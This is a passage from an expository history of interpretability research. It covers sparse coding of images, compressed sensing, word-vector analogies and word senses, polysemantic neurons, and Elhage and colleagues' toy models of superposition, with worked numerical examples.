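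The algorithm then holds the coefficients fixed and adjusts each element slightly to reduce E, averaged over many patches. Differentiating E shows that the change in φᵢ at each pixel is proportional to the average of the product of aᵢ and the remaining error at that pixel. Element *i* therefore gradually absorbs any pattern that reconstructions repeatedly lack while it is active. Doubling every element and halving every coefficient would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each element to keep the coefficients' variances equal.

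They first tested the procedure on artificial images built from known sparse components, and it recovered the components even when these overlapped. They then trained 192 elements on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. They had filtered the photographs to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail and to remove the finest detail. The elements started random and stabilized after about 400,000 patches.

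Most of the resulting elements looked like short pieces of edge, each confined to part of the patch, with its own orientation and scale. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, but their proportions differed. Their average bandwidth, the range of spatial frequencies to which an element is tuned, was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. They were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while those of simple cells are about twice as long as they are wide. The squared reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

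Principal components of similar patches, by contrast, spread over the whole patch, and most resemble the receptive field of no known cell in the visual cortex. Olshausen and Field also describe a control that keeps the amount of variation at each spatial frequency in a photograph but scrambles how the frequencies line up. The edges disappear, yet the principal components look the same, because they depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, which do not capture the edges.

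The experiment shows that sparsity and accurate reconstruction are enough to produce edge-like elements from photographs. It is weaker evidence that the visual cortex has these objectives, because closely related methods could give similar results. One is independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent components. Foldiak and Endres note that it is equivalent to sparse coding under certain conditions. Olshausen and Field left other properties of simple cells unexplained, such as their sensitivity to the direction of movement.

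In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) focused on dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions. The elements of such an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be perpendicular to one another. An element may match an image patch well and still have a coefficient of zero if others account for the patch better. This makes the coefficients a nonlinear function of the image, which might explain the mild nonlinearities that physiologists had measured in simple cells.

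### Three rays in a plane

A small example shows how sparsity can identify directions that variance cannot. Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features along directions 120° apart:

**u**₁ = (1, 0), **u**₂ = (−½, √3/2), **u**₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each input contains exactly one of the three features. The features are equally common, and each has a positive strength *s* with the same distribution. The data therefore lie on three rays from the origin.

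Because the three directions add up to zero, the average pattern is zero. If m₂ is the average of s², the covariance matrix is

(m₂/3)(**u**₁**u**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**u**₂ᵀ + **u**₃**u**₃ᵀ) = (m₂/2) × the identity matrix

The variance is therefore m₂/2 in every direction, so principal component analysis fails here, as it does with two perpendicular features that vary equally. At most one direction in any perpendicular pair it returns can lie along a feature.

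The problem is now to find a dictionary of three elements of length 1 that reconstructs the data exactly, using non-negative coefficients with the smallest possible sum. A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, and the two are equal only if the vectors all point the same way. The coefficients for a data point at distance *s* from the origin therefore add up to at least *s*, and to exactly *s* only if some element points along the point's ray. The three true directions are the only dictionary that achieves this minimum for every point. Rotating all three elements by 10° increases the total of the coefficients over all the data by 29%, and rotating by 60° doubles it.

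The penalty affects whether the best coefficients are sparse. If coefficients may be negative and the penalty is the sum of their squares, the best coefficients for **u**₁ are (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), even with the correct dictionary. Their squares add up to ⅔, less than the 1 for (1, 0, 0). If the penalty is the sum of absolute values, (1, 0, 0) is better, because its sum is 1 and the spread-out solution's is 4/3.

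The result also depends on the data, because if the points formed a round Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, there would be no rays, and rotating the dictionary would not change the average value of the objective function. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) explain that principal component analysis assumes Gaussian data. Independent component analysis drops this assumption, but its standard form cannot find more directions than the data has dimensions.

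Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997), in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, ran a harder version of the three-ray test. They mixed three non-negative sources into two channels, with all three sources active at once. The source strengths followed an exponential distribution, so small values were common and large ones rare. Their algorithm typically found the correct directions within 20 iterations, with four sources as well as three. It estimated the vectors' lengths less precisely.

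They found the directions but could not recover the sources. With the three directions above, strengths of (3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0) produce the same point, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. A sparse method returns (2, 0, 0) in both cases. A method can therefore learn a dictionary from data that is too dense to decode.

Lewicki and Sejnowski also applied their method to recorded speech, in segments of 64 samples. A learned dictionary of 128 elements needed about 2.2 bits per sample, compared with 3.9 for a dictionary of 128 standard sine-like waves. The method is not specific to sound or images, and researchers later used sparse coding on vectors that represent words.

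### Coefficients from a known dictionary

Suppose that the dictionary is known and that only the coefficients are missing. A layer of *n* units has the pattern

**h** = a₁**u**₁ + a₂**u**₂ + … + a_d**u**_d

in which *d*, the number of features, is larger than *n*. There are *n* equations for *d* unknowns, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit. If at most *k* coefficients are nonzero, however, there may be only one solution. It is unique whenever no 2*k* of the directions are linearly dependent, since two different solutions would differ in at most 2*k* coefficients and their difference would produce a pattern of zero.

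This condition could hold with as few as 2*k* units, but it gives no practical way to find the solution. With 10,000 features of which 10 are active, there are about 3 × 10³³ possible sets of active features to try. Compressed sensing, a field that took shape between 2004 and 2006, showed that a few more measurements make the search easy. From about *k* log(*d*/*k*) suitable measurements, one can recover a vector with *k* nonzero entries out of *d* by choosing, among all the vectors that fit, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Standard methods can minimise this sum without trying every set. For 10 active features out of 10,000, *k* log(*d*/*k*) is about 69, and the required number of measurements is a small multiple of that.

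A measurement here is a weighted sum of the entries, so each unit's activity in **h** counts as one measurement of the features. Each measurement should depend on many entries, because measuring them one at a time would give zero nearly every time. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, considered a signal of length *N* that consists of a few spikes at unknown positions. Each frequency in such a signal depends on every spike. They proved that a random sample of frequencies almost always determines the signal exactly if the sample is larger than a constant multiple of the number of spikes times log *N*. Candes and Tao (2006), in *Near-Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, extended the approach to other random measurements.

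Such recovery is nonlinear, which greatly reduces the number of units needed. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review results for a single linear map that has to read back every combination of *k* active features. This map needs a layer whose width grows nearly as *k*², whereas sparse optimisation needs a width that grows as *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor. The *k*² arises because random directions in a layer of width *n* typically overlap by about 1/√*n*. In the worst combination, the errors from *k* active features all have the same sign and add up to about *k*/√*n*, which is small only if *n* is much larger than *k*². In most combinations the total error is smaller, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

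For a particular dictionary, an older test uses its coherence μ, the largest overlap (ignoring sign) between any two elements of length 1. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that minimising the sum of absolute values recovers the right coefficients whenever

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

The three directions in the plane have a coherence of ½, so the test guarantees recovery of one active feature but not two. The test is easy to apply, but it often greatly understates how many active features can be recovered. Among 10,000 random directions over 1,000 units, the two closest overlap by about 0.18, so the test guarantees recovery of only three active features. In practice, recovery usually succeeds with on the order of a hundred.

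Simpler decoders need dictionaries whose elements overlap less. If two elements overlap by 0.8 and only one is active, with strength 1, taking the dot product with each gives 1 and 0.8, so the inactive element looks active too. Matching pursuit, an iterative method, selects the element that matches best, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what remains. In this case nothing remains after the first subtraction, so the inactive element is never selected. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, note that theory guarantees recovery in a single step only for dictionaries with low coherence. This restriction matters for sparse autoencoders because they replace the repeated search with one fast pass through a small network.

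### When the dictionary is unknown

Compressed sensing assumes that the dictionary of directions is known. Someone studying a trained network has only the patterns, just as Olshausen and Field had only their photographs, and must infer both the dictionary and the coefficients. The usual approach, like theirs, alternates between the two and may settle on a solution that is not the best. Even the best solution may be wrong, so a separate body of theory addresses when the dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data determine it.

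The order of a dictionary's elements is arbitrary, and so is their scale unless the method fixes it. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, no amount of data can separate them. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved in 2015 that order and scale are the only ambiguities under three conditions: each data point uses at most *k* elements, different sets of *k*-sparse coefficients always produce different patterns, and the data include enough examples of enough combinations. When these conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data exactly, with *k* coefficients per point and a dictionary of the right size, has found the true dictionary. But the proof can require far too many combinations to collect.

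*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) cites two recent results for sparse autoencoders. Tang and colleagues (2025) show that only the true features minimise an approximate version of the training objective, which is valid when features are sparse enough. Cui and colleagues (2026) prove recovery for extremely sparse features when no two directions have a positive dot product. The three rays meet this condition, since their dot products are −½. But an *n*-dimensional space has room for at most 2*n* such directions, so the theorem cannot cover a layer with ten times as many features as units.

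These theorems all assume that sparse features generated the data. Dorrell drops that assumption and derives conditions that any dictionary must meet to minimise squared error plus the sum of non-negative coefficients. The conditions relate the angle between two elements to how they occur together. Sparse features that turn on and off independently are stable at any angle. Mutually exclusive categories are stable if their directions are perpendicular, and at any angle if each category is absent at least half the time. But an optimal dictionary never contains an element that is active only when another is.

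Real features often violate that last condition. For example, every dog is an animal. Suppose a network represents "animal" along **u** and adds a perpendicular direction **v** when the animal is a dog, both with strength 1. With **u** and **v** as the dictionary, the sparsity penalty for a dog is 1 + 1 = 2. If (**u** + **v**)/√2 replaces **v**, the penalty for a dog falls to √2, about 1.41, and the penalty for other animals remains 1. The new dictionary still reconstructs every pattern exactly, and it uses one active element for a dog instead of two. Sparse dictionary learning will therefore favor it, even though its "animal" element is off for dogs.

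If **v** sometimes occurred without **u**, this replacement would fail, because no non-negative combination of **u** and (**u** + **v**)/√2 equals **v**. The problem would return if the dictionary had a third element, because it could then keep **u** and **v** for inputs that contain one feature and use (**u** + **v**)/√2 for inputs that contain both in equal strength, again reducing the sum of the coefficients for the pair from 2 to 1.41. Dorrell shows that as a dictionary becomes very wide, it ends up with a separate element for every ray that contains data, even if only a few features produced those rays.

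Dictionary size also affected the elements learned from photographs. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009) had obtained edge-like elements from dictionaries about twice overcomplete. When they made the dictionary larger or the code sparser, new families of elements appeared.

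## Word vectors and neurons with mixed meanings, 2003 to 2021

From 2003, neural networks trained on text gave dictionary learning a new kind of data, a learned vector for each word in the vocabulary. Meanwhile, researchers studying image-recognition networks disagreed about whether individual neurons had meanings.

### Learning about sentences that never occurred

*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea behind Hinton's family-tree network to ordinary text on a large scale. A language model estimates the probability of each possible next word from the words before it. The standard method at the time was the n-gram model, which counts how often each word follows each short sequence in the training text. Longer sequences are too rare to count. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, and almost none of them appear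 in any text. When a sequence isn't in the training text, an n-gram model falls back on the frequencies of shorter ones. It can't use the similarity between "cat" and "dog", because they are separate entries in its table.

The 2003 network gives each word a vector of 30 to 100 numbers and uses the same table of vectors for every position in the text. To predict the next word, it looks up the vectors of the previous few words and joins them end to end into one long vector **x**. It then calculates a score for every word in the vocabulary:

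**y** = **b** + W**x** + U tanh(**d** + H**x**)

W, U and H are matrices of weights, **b** and **d** act as thresholds, and tanh maps each hidden unit's total into the range from −1 to 1. The probability of word *i* is e^(yᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(yⱼ) over all words *j*. Backpropagation adjusts the word vectors along with the weights to make the actual next word more probable.

Because similar words tend to follow "cat" and "dog", training gives the two words similar vectors. The scores change smoothly with **x**, so whatever the network learns about text containing "cat" also affects its predictions for text containing "dog". In Bengio and colleagues' example, seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" in training should make "A dog was running in a room" more likely. Six of the seven words differ between the two sentences, so the first sentence should make 2⁶ − 1 = 63 others more likely.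 With ten interchangeable words in each of the six positions, the number would be almost a million. This is the same kind of generalization as from chimpanzees to gorillas, except that the network learns the patterns instead of having them designed by hand.

The researchers measured perplexity, the geometric mean of 1/P, where P is the probability that the model gave to each actual word. A model that always gave equal probability to 100 words, including the actual one, would have a perplexity of 100. On the Brown corpus, a collection of about 1.2 million words of English, the best network had a perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model. With 14 million words of news for training, the difference was smaller, at 109 against 117. The researchers had averaged these networks' predictions with those of an n-gram model, but without this averaging one network still beat the best n-gram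 model on the Brown corpus, with a perplexity of 268. Extending the context from two words to four improved the network but made almost no difference to the n-gram models.

### Gender and plural as vector differences

Training on the news text took three weeks on 40 processors, mostly because the network had to score every word in the vocabulary for each prediction. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced two simpler models without a nonlinear hidden layer. CBOW predicts a word from the words around it, and skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Both could learn good vectors from a very large text in less than a day.

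In another paper from 2013, Mikolov and two other colleagues reported that some relations between words appear as roughly constant differences between their vectors. For example, "woman" minus "man" is close to "queen" minus "king", and "cars" minus "car" is close to "apples" minus "apple". This pattern would arise if the network represented gender or number as a fixed direction added to the rest of the word's meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* cites this result as one reason to think of features as directions.

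The test consists of analogy questions of the form "*a* is to *a\** as *b* is to what?" The program calculates **a\*** − **a** + **b** and answers with the word whose vector has the largest cosine with the result, excluding the three words in the question. Only the expected word counts as correct. The larger of the 2013 test sets has 19,544 questions about 14 relations, nine grammatical and five semantic, such as capital cities and currencies. According to ACL's *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*, CBOW correctly answered 64% of the grammatical questions and 24% of the semantic ones, while skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the semantic ones. Random guessing would get almost none right, and the models had not been trained on analogies.

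In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) showed that a correct answer need not depend on a constant difference. Suppose "scream" lies at an angle of 0° in a plane, "screaming" at 10°, and the next closest word at −40°. Adding a short vector that points the wrong way might turn the result to −11°. "Screaming" is then 21° away and the other word 29° away, so the program still gives the right answer because "screaming" is the nearest neighbour of "scream".

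To measure this effect, Linzen tested several methods that ignore or misuse the difference. For plurals, choosing the word closest to *b* was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the difference instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. Across all relations, the standard method averaged 60% on one set of vectors, while choosing the nearest neighbour of *b* averaged 24%. If the difference were constant, reversing the questions should not affect accuracy, but accuracy on common capitals fell from 90% to 53%. The standard method also depended on excluding the words in the question from the possible answers. Without that rule, the closest word to **a\*** − **a** + **b** was *b* itself in 93% of cases and *a\** in another 5%.

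The standard method always beat these alternatives, so the differences still carry information. The amount varies by relation, and most of the apparent success with plurals had another explanation. Accuracy was lower in later tests with a wider range of relations, although methods that learned a relation from many word pairs recovered some relations that a single difference missed.

### Sparse codes for words

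Even if relations correspond to directions, the individual numbers in a word vector have no particular meaning. In the 2003 network, the word vectors affect the predictions only through weighted sums. Rotating all the vectors by a matrix Q and replacing the weights H with HQᵀ would leave the predictions unchanged, since (HQᵀ)(Q**x**) = H**x**. No set of axes is better for the task than another, so an investigator has to find the meaningful directions some other way.

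Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied sparse coding to word vectors. They started with four existing sets of vectors, with 48 to 300 dimensions, and learned dictionaries with 10 or 20 times as many elements. Each word's new vector consisted of its coefficients, more than 90% of which were zero. Averaged over seven language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the new vectors scored 75.2 out of 100 and the originals 71.0. Replacing every nonzero coefficient with 1, in a version that allowed no negative coefficients, raised the average slightly further, which suggests that performance on these tasks depended mostly on which coefficients were nonzero, not on their size.

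To test whether people could understand the new dimensions, the researchers used a "word intrusion" task. They picked the four words with the highest values on a dimension and added a fifth word that had a low value on it but a high value on another dimension. A judge had to spot the fifth word, which is "identity" in the list "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". Three judges each answered 100 questions about the original vectors and 100 about the sparse ones. The judges were right 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

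This is direct evidence that people find the sparse dimensions more coherent, but the original axes were a weak baseline because they were arbitrary. The test also used only the dimensions that varied most and only the top words in each, so a dimension could pass and still have an unrelated meaning for words further down the list.

### Taking "tie" apart

A word such as "tie" has one vector but several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have had:

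**v**(tie) ≈ α₁**v**(tie₁) + α₂**v**(tie₂) + …

They call this "linear superposition", meaning simply a weighted sum.

Their argument starts from a simplified model of text in which the topic is a vector, and words whose vectors point in a similar direction are more likely to appear. They derive from this that a word's vector can be predicted by averaging the vectors of the words around it, over all its occurrences, and multiplying the average by a matrix shared by all words. For words left out when fitting the matrix, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of about 0.95. If 60% of the occurrences of "tie" refer to clothing and 40% to drawn matches, the overall average is 0.6 times the average for clothing plus 0.4 times the average for matches. Multiplying by the matrix preserves these weights, so the word's vector is a sum of vectors for its meanings, each weighted by how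 often that meaning occurs.

Arora and colleagues tested the claim by creating artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with a new token, and trained a vector for the token. They also predicted the token's vector from those of the original two words. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine between the predicted and trained vectors was 0.91 for GloVe, a widely used method, and 0.72 for another method. For real ambiguous words, they made a vector for each meaning from its dictionary definition and example sentences. The cosine between a word's vector and the closest weighted sum of its meanings' vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76. With three meanings, a random vector in 300 dimensions would typically reach about 0.1. Some closeness is expected anyway, though, because a definition is about the word it defines.

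The parts of a word's vector can't be recovered from their sum alone, but the clothing sense of "tie" should share a direction with "trousers" and "blouse". The researchers therefore learned one dictionary for the whole vocabulary, with about 2,000 elements for 300-dimensional vectors and at most five elements per word. They chose its size using repeated runs from different random starts, and a large fraction of the elements reappeared across runs.

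They labelled each element by the words closest to it. For two ambiguous words, the five elements were:

| Word | Nearest words to each of its five elements |
|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse / season, teams / scoreline, goalless / wires, cables / operatic, soprano |
| spring | beginning, until / dampers, brakes / flower, flowers / creek, brook / humid, winters |

The opera element for "tie" is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say the last one or two elements are often wrong. They discarded about 100 elements that seemed to have no meaning.

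Arora and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous words. For each word, it had to pick the correct meanings from a list of 20, each described by eight related words. Some were meanings of that word, and the rest were meanings of other words. When the method chose four meanings, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true ones. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well. The result was not due to the dictionary elements alone, because the scoring also used the word's original vector. Arora and colleagues added it because 2,000 elements were too few to distinguish every meaning.

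### Do neurons have better meanings than random directions?

There is little reason to expect a single number in a word vector to mean anything. In image networks, however, several groups had found hidden neurons that seemed to detect particular things, usually by looking at the images that activated each neuron most.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether this method would also find meanings for directions that were not neurons. They chose random directions in a layer's activation space and found the images whose activation patterns had the largest dot product with each. They did this for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, which was trained to recognise objects in photographs. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single neuron. One random direction picked out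 digits with a straight upper stroke or a round lower one. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that the neuron axes are no more meaningful than random directions.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion by scoring neurons against labelled images. Their dataset marked which pixels belonged to each of 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and parts of objects. They studied convolutional networks, in which each neuron has an activity at every position in the image. For each neuron, they highlighted the positions where its activity was in the top 0.5% across the whole dataset. They then compared the highlighted area with the area of each concept:

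score = area in both ÷ area in either

The researchers classed a neuron as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04, then counted how many different concepts had at least one detector.

They applied this test to a layer of 256 neurons in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, and then to the same layer after a random rotation. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the rotated axes yielded 80% fewer different detectors. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, reports significant drops for two other versions of AlexNet, including one trained on objects.

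The disagreement comes partly from what each test measures. Suppose one neuron detects lamps and another detects wheels, each with activities up to 10 and rarely both active at once. The direction (0.8, 0.6) then reaches up to 8 for a lamp and 6 for a wheel. Someone who inspects only the few images with the highest values will see only lamps and take the direction for a lamp detector. At a lower threshold, the direction also responds to wheels, which reduces its score for lamps. Szegedy and colleagues inspected only the images with the highest values and judged them by eye, while the 2017 test included more moderate responses and counted the results.

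The 2017 test is therefore better evidence on whether the axes are special, but it can miss meanings that have no label. Among the neurons that people could interpret, human judges accepted only 37% of the test's labels in the network's first layer, compared with 71% in the layer used for the rotation test.

Its threshold of 0.04 was also low. If the highlighted area and the concept's area are equally large, that score means they share less than 8% of their area, so most of a "lamp" neuron's strong responses could be to other things. It also kept only the best label for each neuron, even when several concepts passed the threshold. The method could show that neurons align with concepts more often than random directions do, but not that each neuron has only one meaning.

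### What a nonlinearity does to the axes

An elementwise nonlinearity, which changes each unit's activity separately, can make a network more likely to align its features with individual units. The most common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A weighted sum gives the same result after a rotation if its weights are rotated too, but a rotation can change which activity ReLU removes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) clockwise by 45° first gives (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0).

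ReLU's effect on features depends on their directions. Suppose two features lie along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and only the second is present, with strength 1. The pattern is (0.71, −0.71), and ReLU turns it into (0.71, 0). Reading out the two features now gives ½ for each, as if both were half present. If each feature had its own neuron, the pattern would be (0, 1), and ReLU would leave it unchanged. With a high enough threshold, ReLU can also remove weak unwanted activity from one such neuron without affecting the other.

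Training can therefore reduce some errors by lining features up with neurons. This applies to the hidden layer of the 2003 language model, where tanh acts on each unit separately, but not to word vectors, because nothing acts on their individual numbers. The rotation experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test the cause, because the researchers rotated the layer only after training. Lining features up with neurons also competes with other ways of reducing error, since a network with more useful features than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature.

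### Cats, cars and dogs

Olah's group examined neurons using feature visualization, which starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a chosen neuron's activity. Generating several images that are as different as possible can reveal whether the neuron responds to more than one kind of thing. In 2017, the group described many of the results as "strange mixtures of ideas", and *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) cites this finding as a reason to doubt that single neurons are the right units of meaning.

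The group's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The generated images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bonnets as separate things, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting a shape shared by cats and cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and in 2020 described them as a major obstacle to their work.

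They aimed to explain a network as a collection of circuits, in which neurons detect features and the weights show how the network builds later features from earlier ones. This worked well where each neuron had one meaning. A car detector in InceptionV1 receives positive weights from a window detector at the top of its field of view and from a wheel detector at the bottom, so its weights give a simple description of a car. *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions that similar neurons appear in different networks, unlike the hidden units of NETtalk, and that researchers answered sceptics by studying a few neurons in great detail.

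Polysemantic neurons make the weights ambiguous. If one neuron responds to three things and feeds another that also responds to three, there are nine possible connections between features, and a single weight doesn't show which matter. A positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron might help a later neuron recognise pets or traffic, or it might help with one and interfere with the other. Each additional layer multiplies the number of possibilities.

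InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects only cars, but in the next layer it spreads the information about cars over many neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network could therefore already separate cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that it combines them because this saves neurons and few photographs have both a car and a dog as their subject. They called this arrangement superposition.

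Polysemantic neurons also prevent anyone from listing a network's features by listing its neurons. Bau explains that Olah's group wanted a complete list to be confident that a model would never do things such as deliberately deceive people. By 2021 the group's members had moved on to language models, where the problem was at least as hard. That year Nelson Elhage and colleagues worked out how small transformers with only attention layers continue repeated passages of text. They had made much less progress on the layers of neurons, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

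## Superposition: more features than dimensions, 2022 to 2026

Olah's group had proposed that InceptionV1 represents cars and dogs in the same neurons so that it needs fewer of them, but they could not test the idea directly without a list of the network's features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves and training very small networks to store them. They call it "superposition" when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that some of the features must overlap.

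### A network with known features

The input to the toy model is a list of *d* feature values, **f** = (f₁, …, f_d). In the sparse experiments, each value is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to pass the list through a layer of *m* units, with *m* smaller than *d*, and then rebuild it:

**h** = W**f**

**f**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**) = ReLU(WᵀW**f** + **b**)

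The layer stores feature *i* along the direction **w**ᵢ, which is column *i* of the matrix W, and the network reads the feature back along the same direction. If only feature *i* is active, with strength 1, readout *j* receives **w**ⱼ·**w**ᵢ plus its bias bⱼ. The dot product is signal when *j* = *i* and interference otherwise. Training minimises the squared errors in **f**′, each weighted by its feature's importance.

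In one experiment, a network with two units had to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three, as principal component analysis might. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stores more features than it has units, however sparse the features are.

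The ReLU helps by removing negative interference. Two features in opposite directions have a negative overlap, so when one is active, the other's readout falls below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero. In a regular pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with the two directions at 72° and −0.81 with the two at 144°. The ReLU removes interference from the negative overlaps, and a negative bias can remove it from the positive ones. With directions of length about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, a single feature of strength 1 would be recovered exactly and the other four would read zero. But the same bias would turn a strength of 0.5 into 0.28, so training has to balance lost signal against remaining interference.

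### Two features in one unit

Shi and colleagues' survey includes an exact calculation for the smallest case. Let f₁ and f₂ be independent features, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. One unit stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂, and the network reconstructs them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Active features | Probability | *h* | Readout | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
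| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| f₁ only | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| f₂ only | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The average total error is 2*p*². A network that stored f₁ perfectly and always reported zero for f₂ would have an average error of *p*, so sharing the unit is better when *p* is below ½. At *p* = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without. Always reporting the average value of f₂ instead of zero would reduce the second network's error to *p*(1 − *p*), and sharing would then be better only when *p* is below ⅓.

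R² is the fraction of a feature's variance that a readout explains. Each feature has variance p(1 − p) and, with the ReLU readout, an average error of p², so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.99 at *p* = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear readout does much worse than a ReLU. The variance of *h* is twice that of f₁, and the covariance of f₁ with *h* equals the variance of f₁. The best linear estimate of f₁ is therefore ½*h* plus a constant, and its R² is ½ for every value of *p*. When only f₁ is present, the linear readouts give about ½ for f₁ and −½ for f₂. Their errors add up to p(1 − p), the same as the error from dropping one feature and guessing its average, so with linear readouts, sharing the unit is no better than using it for one feature. Someone using a linear probe could therefore conclude that the network represents f₁ poorly, although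 a ReLU would recover it almost perfectly.

### Sudden changes

Suppose errors in f₁ have importance 1 and errors in f₂ have importance *I*, which is less than 1. Dropping f₂ then costs *Ip* and sharing the unit costs (1 + I)p². Sharing is better when

p < I/(1 + I)

For *I* = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09. At the threshold the two codes are equally good, but a slight change in *p* makes the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1).

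Elhage and colleagues mapped similar boundaries for features with graded strengths. They calculated the loss of each candidate code and trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance. Both methods showed regions where the network drops the second feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it the whole unit. The researchers call the jumps between these regions phase changes, by analogy with melting or boiling.

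Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced several of the main results, and their comments appeared with the paper. The Redwood group found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for two features and one unit, without biases, and found that one of the transitions is gradual. He also found another solution when both features are common and important. In this solution, the network gives them nearly equal weights, so the unit stores their sum and the network cannot distinguish them.

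### Pentagons and tetrahedra

To study larger networks, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important features to a layer of 30 units. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives:

Dᵢ = |**w**ᵢ|² / Σⱼ (**ŵ**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ)²

Here **ŵ**ᵢ is **w**ᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes *j* = *i*. A feature at right angles to all others has a share of 1, and any overlap reduces that share. As the features became sparser, the number of dimensions per stored feature fell, but over a wide range of sparsity it stayed at ½, where the features formed opposite pairs. The shares of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape.

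| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Each of these shapes occupied its own set of dimensions, perpendicular to the others. With five features in three dimensions, for example, three could form a triangle and the other two could point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it, so features in the triangle would not interfere with those in the pair. This arrangement limits how many features can interfere with any one readout.

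The shapes changed when some features were rarer than others or when features were correlated. As one feature of a pentagon became rarer, the others moved towards it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched to representing the other four as two opposite pairs and dropping the rare one. Features that always occurred together tended to have perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there was too little room. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where their interference did no harm. When features that occurred together were also common, the network often merged them into one direction.

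Elhage and colleagues suspected that the regular shapes were partly peculiar to their model. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis and colleagues analysed a different toy model, which computes a quadratic function. They also found that features compete for a total capacity no larger than the number of dimensions, but their model tends to put many features into one large block instead of small polygons. According to Shi and colleagues, features in that model share dimensions only if the average of f⁴ is more than three times the square of the average of f², where f is the feature's value. If a feature is +1 or −1 with probability *p*/2 each, and 0 otherwise, the ratio is 1/*p*, so sparsity matters in this model too, and *p* has to be below ⅓.

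### How much overlap is unavoidable

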